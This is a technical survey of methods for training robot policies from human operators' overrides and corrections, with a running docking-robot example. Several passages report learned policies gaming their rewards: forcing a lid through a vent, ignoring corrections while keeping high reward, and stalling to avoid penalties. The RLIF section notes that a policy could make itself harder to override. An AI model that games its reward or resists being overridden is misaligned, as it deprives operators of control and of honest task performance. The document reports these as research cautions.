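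Δ(*b*, *s*) − (*h* − *b*) = (*b* + Δ(*b*, *s*)) − *h*.

The right-hand side is the error of a policy that predicts the operator's whole action. Suppose that in two similar situations the docking operator turns right at 20, while the base action *b* is 6 left in one and 2 left in the other. The residuals are 26 and 22, and a network that receives *b* can fit both with the rule "20 minus *b*". This rule cancels the base action, so the small network has to learn to dock from a handful of corrections.

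Guo and colleagues prove that the two problems are equivalent when the network can represent any function. A small network with a penalty on large corrections can't, so the two may differ in practice. In their simulation of a robot placing a soft pad, the base policy succeeded 57.5% of the time. Adding the residual raised this to 95.0% when the base action was not an input and lowered it to 40.0% when it was. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, leaving out the base action raised success from 25% to 70% on the belt task but lowered it from 100% to 75% on the book task.

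The loss that Guo and colleagues use is

sum of [*w* × Huber(Δ − *y*) + λ‖Δ‖²],

where the *Huber loss* is squared for small errors and grows more slowly for large ones. During an override, the target *y* is the correction. At other times it is the residual network's own current output, on the assumption that an operator who doesn't step in finds the robot's action acceptable. The λ term pulls the residual towards zero wherever there are no corrections to learn from. Half of each batch comes from overrides, as in IWR.

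The program also adjusts the corrections for speed, because people slow down for delicate movements and a policy that copied every step exactly would learn to be slow. It follows the operator's path for as far as the base policy would have moved in one step, and uses the point it reaches as the target. Without this adjustment, the 95.0% fell to 77.5%.

A real robot arm had to plug three kinds of connector into a power strip, and two hours of human work raised its success rate from 10.0% to 53.3%. With the same two hours, HG-DAgger reached 20.0% and HIL-SERL, which learns from reward, reached 3.3%. Each figure comes from 30 trials.

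Guo and colleagues extended the idea to models that outsiders cannot retrain. When an operator corrected a robot controlled by GPT-6 Astra, the system added the positions where the override began and ended to the model's next prompt. The success rate rose from 94.8% to 99.6% on a simulated task of putting a mug in a microwave, and from zero to 50% on attaching a camera to a tripod.

A residual that acts all the time can spoil movements that the base already performs well. In *When, Where, and What to Correct*, Singh, Caniot and colleagues (2026) therefore trained a gate to switch the residual on only where an operator would have helped. They trained one version with the five steps before each correction as positive examples, and another with the steps during it. In ten new runs without an operator, the first version switched on in all ten and the second in none. Once a correction is under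 way, the person has already moved the robot, so a gate trained on those steps learns to recognise situations that the robot doesn't reach alone. The steps before a correction, which Liu and colleagues exclude as bad examples of what to do, are therefore useful for teaching a gate when the robot needs help.

The gate may switch on during a run but at the wrong moment. In a test on one task, inserting a marker into a groove, it anticipated 17 of 36 unseen corrections.

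Singh and colleagues also found that people corrected the seven-joint arm by moving its joints in a few fixed combinations. Each correction was a list of seven numbers, but two or three directions in this seven-dimensional space accounted for 96.0–97.7% of the squared size of the corrections. Similarly, if the docking robot's operator always straightens it by speeding up one wheel and slowing the other by the same amount, every correction is a multiple of (1, −1), and the residual policy has to learn one number instead of two.

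Singh and colleagues kept the gate and these directions fixed and trained the residual by reward. Over three tasks, success rose from 12 of 36 trials with the base alone to 27. A residual that directly imitated the corrections through the same gate succeeded in 11. It had only eight to ten corrected runs per task to learn from, far fewer than Xu and colleagues used, and it wasn't confined to the two or three directions. But even when the researchers confined it to those directions, training reduced its error on unseen corrections by only 4%.

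### What imitation leaves out

Lin objected that a robot which only copies needs an expert teacher. The objection also applies to corrections, because a clumsy correction has as much weight in an imitation loss as a good one. IWR and Sirius set weights by who was in control and when, so a correction that made things worse gets the same weight as one that helped.

Averaging corrections can make a policy somewhat better than its teacher. Suppose the ideal turn is 20 degrees a second, and in three similar situations the operator turns at 14, 22 and 24. A policy trained on squared error will output 20, which is better than any of the three. This may be why MILE's policy did better in simulation than the program that corrected it. But if the operator always turns 5 degrees a second too fast, more corrections will only make the robot copy that error more exactly.

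Imitation also doesn't capture the reason for a correction. *OopsieRecover* argues that this is why, when corrections are added as ordinary training examples, success in new situations depends on having enough corrections from similar ones. Its system also asks the operator to describe the correction in words. A vision-language model then proposes several possible reasons, and the system keeps those that fit all the corrections collected so far.

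*Graph-Reweighted Behavior Cloning with Human Interventions for Precise Robotic Manipulation* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the imitation loss but weights each short series of actions by its progress toward success. A program links similar-looking moments from different runs and estimates the fewest steps from each moment to a success. If the docking robot is 100 steps from success before a series of actions and 80 steps after it, the series gets extra weight. If the robot is 110 steps away afterwards, the series gets zero weight, whoever was in control. The program detected 92 of 100 moments that people had marked as setbacks within successful runs, while the best alternative detected 69.

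After a few rounds of corrections and retraining, the policies reached 91% success on precise real-robot tasks. This is a step away from pure imitation, because the weights come from the results of actions rather than from the operator's presence. But the policy still learns only from actions that a person or an earlier policy carried out. If neither has ever docked the robot well from the left, changing the weights won't supply an example of how to do it.

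## Training the agent on the results of its actions

The log continues after an operator's correction and records a reward for every step, so it shows whether the robot then docked or drove into the wall. Reinforcement learning also uses this part of the log, as Lin did with taught lessons, so it can give more credit to the corrections that worked.

### Crediting an override with what followed

*Q-learning* is a standard way to do this. It keeps an estimate, *Q*(*s*, *a*), of the total future reward from taking action *a* in situation *s*. After each recorded step, it adjusts the estimate:

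*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← *Q*(*s*, *a*) + η × [*r* + γ × max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)].

Here *r* is the reward for the step and *s*′ is the situation it led to. The maximum is over all the actions *a*′ the robot could take there. γ is the discount on later rewards, and the learning rate η sets how far the estimate moves. The bracket is the difference between the old estimate and a new one. The new estimate combines the reward the robot received with the estimated value of continuing in the best known way.

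Take the step at 50.0 seconds in the docking log, where the robot is 10 centimetres left of the centre line. The policy proposes turning left at 6 degrees a second, and the operator turns right at 20. Suppose the current estimates are −298 for the left turn and −300 for the right turn, so the policy prefers left. The operator's turn brings a reward of −1 and a slightly straighter position, where the best action has an estimated value of −250. With γ = 1 and η = 0.1, the estimate for the right turn becomes

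−300 + 0.1 × [−1 − 250 + 300] = −295.1.

The policy now turns right, and replaying the step would move the estimate closer to −251. If the operator had turned the robot too far and left it just as crooked on the other side, where the best value is −300, the estimate would have fallen to −300.1 and the policy would still turn left. An imitation method would have copied the operator's turn in both cases.

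The −250 depends on later steps. The last step of the run ends on the charger with a reward of 0, so its estimate moves towards 0. When the program next replays the second-to-last step, that step's estimate moves towards −1, and so on back through the run. Each replay carries the result back by one step, so the program has to draw from the log many times before the docking affects a turn made ten seconds earlier. The program needs the autonomous steps after the override because they connect the operator's turn to the docking.

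The estimate for the left turn stays at −298 because the robot never made the turn. Plain Q-learning gets no direct information from a rejected proposal.

### Learning from actions the agent did not choose

The update doesn't depend on who chose the action. Turning right at this spot led to the recorded position and reward, whether the operator, the current policy or last week's policy was steering. Because of the maximum, the estimate also assumes the best known action at the next step, even if the operator did something worse. Methods with this property are called *off-policy*. An on-policy method uses the current policy's own runs to estimate how well that policy does, so it can't simply mix in an operator's steps, and its data goes out of date whenever the policy changes.

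If the network overrates an action that nobody has tried, such as turning right at 60 degrees a second, that overestimate can become the maximum, and training then passes the error back to earlier steps. Letting the robot act corrects this, because it tries the overrated action and the log then records the result. In Res-HIL, Iavorskaia and colleagues also train two *Q* networks and use the lower estimate.

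A robot with continuous actions can't compare every possible wheel speed to find the one with the highest *Q* value. Most systems therefore train the policy to output actions to which the *Q* network gives high values, and use the policy's action in place of the maximizing one.

### Where the reward comes from

Someone still has to supply *r*. This is easy for the docking robot, since the charger's contacts carry a current only when the robot has docked. Folding a shirt produces no such signal, so a person has to judge each run or train a network to do it.

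Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, trained such a success detector for each of their tasks. They typically collected 200 camera images of success and 1,000 of anything else, which took about five minutes. The detectors were generally more than 95% accurate, but a detector that checks every step has many chances to be wrong. In a 600-step docking run, a false-alarm rate of 1% would produce about six false successes before the robot reached the charger. Luo and colleagues collected extra images where necessary to fix errors like these.

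A reward can also accurately measure the wrong outcome. One of Iavorskaia and colleagues' tasks required fitting a lid into a vent one edge before the other, because forcing it could damage the parts. A policy trained with HIL-SERL, Luo and colleagues' method, succeeded in 84% of trials under this rule, but would have scored 100% if pushing the lid straight through the opening had counted. A detector that checks only whether the lid is in place wouldn't discourage this shortcut.

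The override itself can serve as the reward signal. This needs no detector, because the log already shows who was in control, but it assumes that operators step in for good reasons.

### The override as a penalty

*Building and Improving Tactical Agents in Real Time through a Haptic-Based Interface* (Stein and Gonzalez, 2015) describes a system in which the harder an instructor pushed against a joystick, the larger the agent's penalty. The force-feedback joystick moved by itself, following the agent's actions, so the instructor could feel what the agent was doing. To correct the agent, the instructor held down a trigger to take control and pushed the joystick where it should go. The agent received full reward for every moment the instructor left it alone.

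The program trained a population of neural networks instead of using Q-learning. It scored each network against the instructor's behaviour and, once a second, adjusted the networks' weights towards those of the best performers. The highest-scoring network controlled the agent.

Two instructors each trained agents from scratch in 20 short sessions per task. In a simple chasing game, the best agent scored 26.0 out of 30, more than either instructor. In a sheep-herding game it scored 25.4 out of 60, a little below the weaker instructor's 29.7. In a driving simulation the agent scored only 1.3 out of 60, compared with 26.6 and 39.4 for the instructors.

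That same driving agent had collected 47.6 of a possible 60 points in reward from its instructor. It spent most of the session following the road, which it did acceptably, and the penalties for missing a turn at a junction were too brief to reduce its total much. The docking robot could also earn a high reward without learning from its corrections. If the operator corrects it for 4 seconds in a 60-second run, a robot that ignores the corrections still keeps at least 93% of the reward.

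Stein and Gonzalez also tried the joystick on agents that had already learned by observing a person. Scores mostly changed little, and one instructor's agents got slightly worse on all three tasks. After a collision, an instructor might have to reverse down the road to get clear, and the agents learned to perform such maneuvers at the wrong times.

*RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) used a simpler penalty with off-policy reinforcement learning. The last step before an override gets a reward of −1 and every other step gets 0, regardless of how long the override lasts or how well it goes. The paper gives the example of a safety driver who brakes hard just before a collision. Copying the driver would teach the car to brake hard, while the penalty teaches it to avoid coming that close to a collision.

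This also removes the need to guess how many steps before the override were bad, because the learning method spreads the penalty back to earlier steps. With a discount of 0.99, a step taken 15 steps before the penalised one has a value of −0.86 if the override was already unavoidable by then. If the robot could still have straightened up, its best action had a value near 0, so little of the penalty reaches the earlier step. But a robot that stands still also gets 0 until somebody overrides it, so the operator has to treat stalling as a mistake.

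RLIF depends on a model of when operators intervene. The operator compares the action they would take, *a*ₕ, with the agent's action, *a*, using their own sense of how good each one is, *Q*ᵣ. The probability of an override is

β if *Q*ᵣ(*s*, *a*ₕ) > *Q*ᵣ(*s*, *a*) + δ, and 1 − β otherwise.

δ is how much worse the agent's action must be before the operator cares, and β is typically 0.95. Suppose δ is 50 and the docking operator rates a right turn at −110. If the robot's choice rates −180, the operator steps in with a probability of 95%, and if it rates −130, with a probability of 5%. Taken literally, that 5% would mean about 30 needless overrides in a perfect 600-step run, so the model is a rough one.

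The theory assumes that β is above one half and that the operator wouldn't override their own way of doing the task. It does not assume that the operator does the task well. If *V*\* is the best achievable total reward, *V*ₕ what the operator would achieve and *V*ᵣ what someone acting on the operator's judgement would achieve, the trained policy's value *V* satisfies

*V*\* − *V* ≤ min(*V*\* − *V*ᵣ, *V*\* − *V*ₕ) + δε / (1 − γ),

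where ε measures how often the policy departs from these two ways of acting. The same analysis of DAgger gives a limit with only *V*\* − *V*ₕ in place of the minimum. An operator who can recognise good docking but not perform it could therefore teach the robot to dock better than they do.

Simulations support this. In one test, the teacher for a two-legged walker was a program that scored about 20 on a scale where 100 is a good reference score. RLIF reached 103, while HG-DAgger, which imitates the corrections, reached 12. When the overrides came at random times, RLIF reached only 19, so most of the useful information was in the timing. RLIF lost its advantage when the teacher scored about 110. It then reached 109, while HG-DAgger with random overrides reached 113.

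The simulated teachers behaved as RLIF assumes, so the tests with a human operator on a real arm are important. The arm learned to fit a peg into a hole with 1.5 millimetres of tolerance, with 100% success after 20 minutes, and to unfold a cloth, with 95% success after seven rounds. A policy could also reduce its penalty for interventions by making itself harder to override, which is a safety risk.

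### HIL-SERL: corrections during trial and error

HIL-SERL uses the success detector's reward and treats the operator's help as a source of good experiences. Training goes as follows:

1. The operator collects images and trains the success detector.
2. The operator records 20 to 30 demonstrations, which go into a demonstration buffer.
3. The robot starts acting on its own policy. Its steps go into a second buffer.
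4. When the robot gets stuck or heads for trouble, the operator takes over with a 3D mouse. These override steps go into both buffers.
5. Meanwhile, the training program draws half of each batch from each buffer, updates the *Q* network and the policy, and regularly sends the new policy to the robot.

The robot therefore improves while the operator watches. Overrides are long and frequent at first, then become shorter and rarer, and they eventually stopped on the tasks where Luo and colleagues plotted them. Luo and colleagues warn operators against repeatedly using long overrides to finish the task for the robot early in training. This inflates the value estimates and can make training unstable, probably because the network starts to assign high values to positions from which only the operator could have succeeded.

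They compared HIL-SERL with HG-DAgger, using the same number of runs and about as many corrections. These are six of their tasks, with 100 test trials each:

| Task | Training time | HG-DAgger success | HIL-SERL success | Seconds per run, HG-DAgger and HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a memory card | 1.5 h | 29% | 100% | 8.3 and 4.8 |
| Fitting a solid-state drive | 1 h | 79% | 100% | 6.7 and 3.3 |
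| Picking up and plugging in a USB cable | 2.5 h | 26% | 100% | 13.4 and 6.7 |
| Mounting a car dashboard part with two arms | 2 h | 41% | 100% | 20.3 and 8.8 |
| Passing an object between two arms | 2.5 h | 79% | 100% | 16.1 and 13.6 |
| Fitting a timing belt with two arms | 6 h | 2% | 100% | 9.1 and 7.2 |

HIL-SERL also reached 100% success on the other tasks, which included assembling a shelf, flipping an object in a pan and whipping a block out of a Jenga tower. A perfect score in 100 trials is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3%. Imitation averaged 49.7% over all the tasks. The HIL-SERL policies were faster because discounting makes an early success worth more than a late one, whereas imitation doesn't reward going faster than the teacher.

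The need for corrections depended on the task. With 200 demonstrations and no overrides, the same learning method succeeded 100% of the time at flipping the object, 48% of the time with the memory card, and never with the dashboard part. With neither, it failed at all three. For the Jenga task, Luo and colleagues used only demonstrations, because an operator could not usefully correct the whip in mid-air.

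Lin and colleagues trained HIL-SERL on five other tasks for their UniIntervene++ comparison, and its success rate ranged from 75% on folding a towel to 90% on plugging in a USB connector. Researchers are still refining the method. *ReF-HIL* (2026), for example, shapes the value estimates around the actions the human chose.

### Starting from a policy that half works

HIL-SERL learns the whole task by trial and error, which becomes slow when the task is long. Res-HIL starts from a policy that has learned from 20 demonstrations, keeps it fixed, and trains only a residual. If *b* is the base action, *h* the operator's action and Δ the residual, the training program minimises the average of

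−*Q*(*s*, *b* + Δ) + 0.005‖Δ‖² + 0.4‖Δ − (*h* − *b*)‖².

The first term favours actions with good expected results, the second keeps the residual small, and the third, which applies only to demonstrations and overrides, pulls the residual towards what the person did. The residual starts at zero, so the robot begins with the base policy's behaviour. A failed run receives a penalty of 2. The small penalties before overrides apply only to the first two overrides in a run, because a successful run with many overrides could otherwise score badly.

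The imitation term mattered most. On the easier peg-insertion task, the full method needed 8 minutes, but without the imitation term, success was only 20% after 30 minutes. When the residual didn't start at zero, the robot took 16 minutes to reach 100%. Learning from the results of actions evidently works much faster here when the robot also copies the corrections.

Iavorskaia and colleagues found that Res-HIL had its largest advantage over HIL-SERL on a task where the arm had to route a cable around a post and then plug it in. With three cameras, the base policy succeeded 70% of the time and Res-HIL 100%, while HIL-SERL never succeeded. HIL-SERL might have learned the task with more than the 45 minutes of training allowed, since Luo and colleagues had needed six hours for their belt task. A base policy trained on 100 demonstrations, which took about an hour to collect, reached 92%, so collecting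 more demonstrations would be a reasonable alternative for some users.

### Learning without a reward function

In Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025), in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, the method, called PVP4Real, has no reward at all. At each override step, the training program pushes the value of the operator's action towards +1 and the value of the policy's rejected action towards −1 by minimising

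(*Q*(*s*, *a*ₕ) − 1)² + (*Q*(*s*, *a*ₙ) + 1)²,

where *a*ₕ is the operator's action and *a*ₙ the policy's. It then spreads these values to other steps with the Q-learning update, setting *r* to zero. The policy learns to choose highly valued actions and also to imitate the operator directly. As in HIL-SERL, half of each batch comes from a buffer of human steps.

For the docking robot, turning right at 50.0 seconds would get a value near +1 and turning left a value near −1. Plain Q-learning ignored the rejected left turn, but PVP4Real uses it. The step just before the override gets a value near γ, because the best next action is the operator's. So PVP4Real, unlike RLIF, doesn't penalize the robot for reaching a position that requires an override, as long as the robot has learned what to do there.

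The method trained a wheeled delivery robot and a four-legged robot in about 15 minutes each, of which about 7 were human supervision. The delivery robot learned from raw camera and depth images in a corridor. It then drove straight in all 20 trials, avoided walking people in 90% and stopped for a person who suddenly appeared in 100%. A policy trained on a similar number of steps of ordinary demonstration succeeded in 25%, 45% and 60% of trials on the same three tasks. The four-legged robot learned to follow a person. In every trial, it kept up through a sharp turn that nobody had made during training, while a policy trained on demonstrations never did.

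On the real robots, Peng and colleagues compared PVP4Real only with behaviour cloning. The gains may therefore come largely from having overrides in the data, and HG-DAgger might have achieved many of the same gains. PVP4Real also assumes that the operator's actions are right, which RLIF was designed to avoid.

### RECAP: labelling actions as better or worse than expected

Q-learning is awkward to use with very large policies, because they generate actions through a long internal process that is hard to adjust towards a higher *Q*. For π\*0.6, Amin and colleagues developed RECAP, a method that turns the problem back into imitation with an extra label.

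They first train a separate network to predict the value *V* of each situation from all the runs collected so far, including demonstrations, autonomous attempts and runs with corrections. From this they calculate each action's *advantage*, which is how much better things went than expected over the next *N* steps:

*A* = (rewards over the next *N* steps) + *V*(situation after *N* steps) − *V*(situation now).

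Suppose the docking robot's value is −300 when the operator takes over and −60 when control returns 40 steps later. The advantage is −40 − 60 + 300, or +200. If the value fell from −150 to −300 over the 15 steps before the takeover, the action at the start of that drift has an advantage of −15 − 300 + 150, or −165.

The training program then adds the line "Advantage: positive" to the policy's input if the advantage is above a threshold for the task, and "Advantage: negative" if not. With these labels in its input, the policy learns to imitate every action in the log, good or bad. When the robot works alone, the input always contains the positive label, so the policy produces the kind of action that had that label in training. The policy can therefore learn from bad runs without repeating them.

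Every human correction gets the positive label, whatever its calculated advantage, but the steps before it can be mislabeled. The value network learns from how runs ended, and runs with a crooked approach will usually end well if operators rescue nearly all of them. The network might then value a crooked approach at close to −100 instead of −300, and the drift that led to it would hardly look like a mistake.

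Amin and colleagues tested RECAP on making espresso, folding laundry and assembling cardboard boxes. The final policies completed more than twice as many espressos and varied laundry items per hour as the same model trained on demonstrations for each task, and failed about half as often. Success rates were above 90% on every task except folding varied laundry, and one robot made espresso for 13 hours straight.

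It is unclear how much the overrides contributed to these gains. For T-shirts and shorts, the robots practised without corrections, with 300 runs in each of two rounds, and completed 50% more items per hour. In a test that required shirts to end up collar up, two rounds of 600 runs, also without corrections, brought the success rate to 97%. For boxes, each round had 600 autonomous runs and 360 with corrections. The number of boxes per hour fell after the first round and doubled after the second, but because each round combined practice and corrections, their effects can't be separated. Amin and colleagues see corrections mainly as a way to fix large mistakes and show the robot solutions it wouldn't find alone, and practice as a way to improve the details.

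Others built on RECAP in 2026. *WCM* (2026) combined it with a new type of value network to train π0.5, an earlier Physical Intelligence model, on a small arm. When a run was failing, a person corrected it until it succeeded, and the log recorded a large negative reward at the point of failure. This addresses the rescued-run problem because the penalty marks the mistake even though the run succeeded. *ExToken* (2026) extends RECAP with a focus on exploration, which in the original is limited to the policy's random variation and what the operators show it. Physical Intelligence has also released a newer model, π0.7, which *Z-1* (2026) cites.

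### What learning from results costs

To limit damage from trial and error, *WCM* restricted its arm's movements and chose off-policy methods, partly to reuse old runs instead of constantly collecting new ones. HIL-SERL relies on a low-level controller that limits contact force while the policy tries random actions. The operator can also prevent damage, but only when a mistake unfolds slowly enough to catch.

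Practice without help may also achieve nothing. When Lin and colleagues removed both the human and the automated help, the robot never succeeded at moving a ring or folding a towel within the training time. A robot that never succeeds gets no reward, so the update has no reward to pass back to earlier actions.

Operator time is the main burden in most of these systems. In Lin and colleagues' comparison, the HIL-SERL operator controlled 39% of the training steps on the ring task and 77% on the towel task. Training on the ring task took 131 minutes, so with the same training time the operator would have steered for about 51 minutes and watched for the rest. RECAP also needs people to judge each run and reset the scene. With 960 box runs in a round and a limit of ten minutes per box, a round could take up to 160 hours of robot time.

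HIL-SERL also trains a separate policy and detector for each task, so the work has to start again with every new one. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) criticises this family of methods for applying reinforcement learning to a whole task, when much of the task may not need trial and error. If the docking robot practised only the last half-metre, for example, each attempt would take perhaps 10 seconds instead of 60, and the operator would need to watch only the part where the robot goes wrong.

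## Combining stored experiences into new behaviour

A log of overrides mostly contains pieces of a task. The operator might straighten the docking robot in one run and steer it around a chair in another, without either run showing a good way to do the whole job. Developers can combine such pieces in four main ways, any of which can produce behaviour that nobody demonstrated. They can blend several recordings of the same movement, join runs that pass through the same place, look up old segments that resemble a new task, or store skills by name and run them in a new order.

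### Blending several recordings of one movement

Campbell and colleagues tested blending on Robonaut, a NASA humanoid robot. An operator used remote control to make its right arm reach for a wrench on a frame, grasp it, hold it briefly, release it and withdraw. The operator did this five times at each of nine wrench positions, for a total of 45 trials. Eight positions were near the corners of a box marking the limits of the arm's reach, and the ninth was near the middle.

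A program then cut each trial into five episodes: reach, grasp, hold, release and withdraw. It added up the squared speeds of all the joints in the arm and hand, a total that rises when the robot starts a movement and falls when it stops. The program began or ended an episode wherever a large peak in this total began or ended, counting a peak as large if it reached 15 times the threshold that marked its start. Campbell and colleagues chose this factor because it gave the number of episodes they expected. Without the finger joints, the program couldn't reliably find the grasp, hold and release.

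The same episode took a different length of time in each trial, so the program stretched or compressed each recording to the average length. Each reach, for example, became 150 steps long. The program then averaged the five trials at each wrench position, step by step, to produce nine standard movements, one for each position. Averaging preserved what the trials had in common and reduced random variation.

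To reach a wrench anywhere else, the robot blended these nine using Verbs and Adverbs, a technique from computer animation. For a wrench at position *p*, the state of the arm and hand at step *t* is

*m*ₜ(*p*) = *a*ₜ + *B*ₜ*p* + Σ *c*ᵢₜ φᵢ(*p*),

where the sum runs over the nine recorded positions. The first two terms are a simple linear rule. If the wrench is a centimetre further to the right, they shift the hand at step *t* by a fixed amount. This rule has only four coefficients for each number it predicts, so it usually can't match all nine recordings. The sum corrects it. Each φᵢ is largest at one recorded position and fades with distance, and the program chooses the coefficients *c*ᵢₜ so that the formula exactly reproduces each standard movement at its own position. Between those positions, the robot makes movements that the operator never made.

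Two simpler methods did worse. AutoGrasp averaged six grasps at a central position into one standard movement and shifted it towards the new wrench position at every step. In simulation the hand ended up in the right place, but it approached distant wrenches from the wrong direction. On the real robot, repeated updates from the vision system gradually added errors. LinearGrasp took a weighted average of all nine movements, giving more weight to the nearer ones, and sometimes missed the wrench. This is probably because distant recordings always keep a little weight, which would pull the hand towards the middle even when the wrench was exactly where the operator had once grasped it.

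With the full method, Robonaut grasped the wrench at 20 of 23 test positions (87%). In simulation it succeeded at more than 99% of 269 targets, some slightly outside the original box. However, the vision system sometimes misjudged the wrench's position, so the hand closed in front of or behind it. Campbell and colleagues blamed the vision system's calibration rather than the blending, and counted these grasps as good both when setting the simulator's criteria and when calculating results. The simulated figure therefore measures how often the hand reached the reported position from a suitable angle, not how often it would have held the wrench. The 20 real grasps may also include some of these cases.

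Blending requires recordings that resemble each other. If the operator reached around opposite sides of an obstacle in two trials, the averaged motion would hit it. Campbell and colleagues warned that one very different episode would skew the result, though they found none in this experiment. They also recommended using the median instead of the average for on/off signals.

The wrench may have been an unusually easy case. In *Manipulation Manifolds*, Jenkins, Bodenheimer and Peters compressed Robonaut's recorded signals into a few dimensions to see whether repeated trials followed the same pattern. Five wrench grasps traced nearly parallel paths, and the episodes were clearly visible. The results were mixed when the robot fitted a power drill onto wheel nuts. When it took the drill out of a holster, none of their methods found meaningful structure, which they attributed to having too little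 data for so much variation.

### Joining runs that share a place

Reinforcement learning can combine runs without averaging them. It follows one run up to a certain situation, then continues from there with a better ending from another. Researchers call this *stitching*.

Suppose the docking robot now starts in a hall. In one run it drives to a doorway by itself, carries on into the kitchen and fails. In another, it is already at the doorway when the operator takes over, turns it right and docks it. To keep the numbers small, treat each leg of the journey as one action. Docking earns a reward of 1, everything else earns 0, and the discount is 0.9. Repeated Q-learning updates then give these values:

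| From | Action | Recorded in | Leads to | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In front of the charger | Drive in | Operator's run | Docked | 1 |
| Doorway | Turn right | Operator's run | In front of the charger | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 |
| Doorway | Drive straight on | Robot's run | Kitchen, where the run fails | 0 |
| Hall | Drive to the doorway | Robot's run | Doorway | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 |

The robot's only run from the hall ended in failure, but driving from the hall to the doorway still gets a value of 0.81, because the update uses the value of the best known action at the doorway instead of the one the robot took. If the robot picks the highest-valued action in each place, it now drives from the hall to the doorway, turns right and docks, a route that neither run contains in full.

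Other training methods would miss this combination. If the program judged each action only by what followed in the same run, driving to the doorway would be worth 0. If developers kept only successful runs for imitation, they would throw away the robot's run and have no example of leaving the hall. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar weakness in the Decision Transformer, a type of network that learns to imitate recorded sequences that lead to a requested total reward. It may therefore not reliably produce a combination that no sequence contains.

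Stitching matters more as tasks get longer. If a task has ten decisions and each run gets each decision right half the time, only one run in 1,024 gets all ten right, but about half of the runs contain the right choice at any given step. *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (2025) makes this argument about scheduling problems, and reports that a policy trained on recorded solutions, including random ones, did better than those solutions.

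The docking example is easier than real data because both runs pass through exactly the same doorway. In real data, a camera never takes quite the same image twice. *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?* (Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues, 2025) compares an ant crawling on a sheet of paper, whose path often crosses itself, with a fly in an empty room, whose path rarely does. When two runs don't share a situation, value can pass between them only if the network treats similar situations from the two runs as nearly the same.

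One test of this used an agent that carries boxes around a grid. The agent practised moving boxes from one quarter of the grid to a neighbouring quarter, then had to move them to the diagonally opposite one. It could do this by making two familiar moves in a row, but its success rate fell quickly as the number of boxes grew. One reason is that the agent may carry a box on to the last quarter while others are still in the middle one. Its training didn't include boxes spread out like that, so it may not choose the right next move.

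In another experiment, some boxes started on their targets during training, but none did in the final test. Agents that learned from what followed in each run also combined their experience, often about as well as agents that used a Q-learning-style update. A larger network helped both kinds of agent, and network size made more difference than training method. These agents collected new experience as they trained, so the results may not carry over to a fixed log of overrides.

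Treating similar situations as the same also causes mistakes. Suppose the hall has two identical doorways, one leading to the charger and the other to a cupboard. If the network can't tell them apart, it will give a value of about 0.81 to driving towards the cupboard. *DaCe-DT* (2026) calls such places "false stitching points" and reports that they also appear when a single network learns several tasks with different reward scales and uneven data. The robot can correct this overestimate, like others, only if it is still practising.

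### Building bridges between runs

Sometimes the log contains two useful segments but no way to get from one to the other. According to *ASTRO* (2025), rewards then can't carry over from one run to the next. Its method generates the missing actions and checks them against a model of how actions change the situation.

*Needlework* (Ren, Hou and Song, 2026) does this with camera images from real robots. Its method, NEEDLE, adds three kinds of bridge to a dataset. A bridge can cut out a detour within a successful run, cross from one successful run to a shorter ending in another, or lead from a failed run to a successful one.

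For two successful runs, a bridge is worth adding only if it saves steps:

steps saved = steps left in the old run − (steps in the bridge + steps left in the new run).

Suppose the docking robot wanders and has 300 steps left before it docks. A 20-step bridge would take it to a point on another run with 150 steps left. The bridge saves 300 − (20 + 150) = 130 steps, or 13 seconds. For a failed run, which has no successful ending to compare with, NEEDLE looks for the shortest total route to success.

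The robot must also be able to follow the bridge. NEEDLE trains one network to propose actions that lead from one recorded observation to another. Any short segment of a run, even a failed one, can serve as a training example because it shows which actions connected two observations. A second network, the verifier, receives the two observations and the proposed actions, and predicts whether the actions will reach the target and after how many steps. To train the verifier, Ren and colleagues pair recorded actions with the place they led to as correct examples, and with places too far ahead or in other runs as incorrect ones.

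The policy then learns from both the original data and the accepted bridges. For each bridge, NEEDLE takes a real camera image from just before it and trains the policy to output the recorded actions leading up to the bridge, then the bridge's new actions. It generates no new images. The training example ends with the bridge because the robot may finish slightly off target, and the other run's next actions could be wrong from that position. The policy learns the rest of the route from that run's own images.

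In 50 trials per policy on each task with a real two-armed robot, NEEDLE's success rate was higher than the best alternative's by 24 percentage points for folding a sweater and 18 points for putting dishes in a rack. Most failures by policies trained with two of the alternatives came from repeating an inefficient movement from the demonstrations, such as folding and unfolding the same sleeve. On three simulated tasks, NEEDLE beat ordinary imitation by an average of 8.4 points. Its policies also recovered more often when Ren and colleagues started them from the middle of a failed run.

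Much of this depends on the verifier. When Ren and colleagues added the same number of unchecked bridges, success on the simulated object-transport task fell from 53.2% to 20.4%. But the verifier makes many mistakes. When they replayed the accepted bridges in simulation, only 61–78% ended within 5 centimetres of the target, depending on the task. The docking robot needs to be within about a centimetre of the centre line, so this wouldn't be accurate enough for its final approach.

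NEEDLE also adds little when the demonstrations are already good. On three simulated tasks with nearly optimal data, it improved success by 0 to 4 points. Ren and colleagues expect short bridges to be inadequate when the robot must stay in contact with an object, rearrange objects substantially or react to feedback on the way. They collected their real-robot data from people using handheld devices and didn't test a log of overrides, which should suit the method because it contains detours, failures and recoveries.

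### Looking up similar segments

With retrieval, the system searches its records for segments that resemble its current task. *STRAP* (2024) does this for a robot that has only a few demonstrations of a new task. It finds similar segments in a large collection of older runs and trains a policy on those rather than on the whole collection.

Searching for segments instead of complete runs makes more of the old data useful. A run in which the docking robot drives to a window contains nothing about chargers, but the part where it passes through a narrow doorway may be what a new task needs. To compare segments, *STRAP* uses a form of *dynamic time warping*, which aligns two sequences that go through the same stages at different speeds. If the robot once passed through the doorway in 40 steps and now needs 60, a step-by-step comparison would match the wrong moments. Time warping can match some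 of the old steps to two new ones each. Robonaut's recordings needed a similar adjustment, but in that case it was already known which episodes belonged together.

*STRAP* did better than earlier retrieval methods, ordinary fine-tuning and training one policy on many tasks. *Retrieval-Augmented Robots via Retrieve-Reason-Act* (Temiraliev, Yang and Zhang, 2026) describes another system, RAEA, which instead retrieves policies and gives them to the network that generates the robot's actions. The paper notes that both systems require someone to have already carried out similar movements on a robot.

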